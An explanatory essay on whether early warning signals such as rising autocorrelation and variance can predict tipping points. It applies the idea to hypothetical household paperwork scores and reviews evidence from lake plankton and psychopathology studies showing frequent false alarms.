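Suppose a family's checking score drops by 20 points after a fortnight's holiday, and each week a fixed fraction of the previous week's gap remains. After three weeks, the gap is 2.5 points if that fraction is 0.5, and nearly 15 points if it is 0.9. Near a tipping point the fraction approaches 1, and the score hardly recovers. Because disturbances then last longer, each week's score resembles the last one more closely (higher autocorrelation) and the scores vary more widely (higher variance). Researchers usually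 look for these two signs because they can calculate them without knowing what the disturbances were.

Early warning indicators have a poor record on real data. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of them on plankton from nine lakes and found that most did no better than chance. On monthly data, one version of a machine learning model correctly identified 92% of the series heading for a critical transition, but only 20% of those that were not. If a panel of 1,000 homes included 100 heading for such a transition, the same accuracy would produce 92 correct alarms and 720 false ones.

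Such failures have several causes. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, explain that the signs can come before harmless, gradual changes, and that a sudden shock can push a system into a new state without its recovery slowing first. In some models, recovery speeds up before the change. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signs even though no abrupt change is coming.

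Early warning signals have met similar trouble when applied to people. Dablander, Pichler and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating critical transitions in psychological systems using early warning signals*, found that the signals are very sensitive to noise and that whether they appear depends strongly on the details of the system. In *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*, rising variability set off more alarms than rising autocorrelation, but more of them were false. The title of a review by Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024), *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, reflects the field's caution. Smit and Snippe had more success looking for a rise in average restlessness rather than relying on slowed recovery.

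It is also unclear whether households have tipping points. A family might gradually lose control of its paperwork without crossing any threshold. A threshold is more likely if the loss reinforces itself, for instance if each month of not reading policies makes the next policy harder to read. Even then, a household panel would need many years to collect data comparable to the lake records, which covered between 9 and 30 years before any transition.

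A researcher who knows when the disturbance happened can skip the statistics and time the recovery directly, by counting the weeks after an outage or a holiday until the parents catch as many planted errors as they did before. If recovery took two weeks last year and takes six this year, someone should ask the family what has changed.
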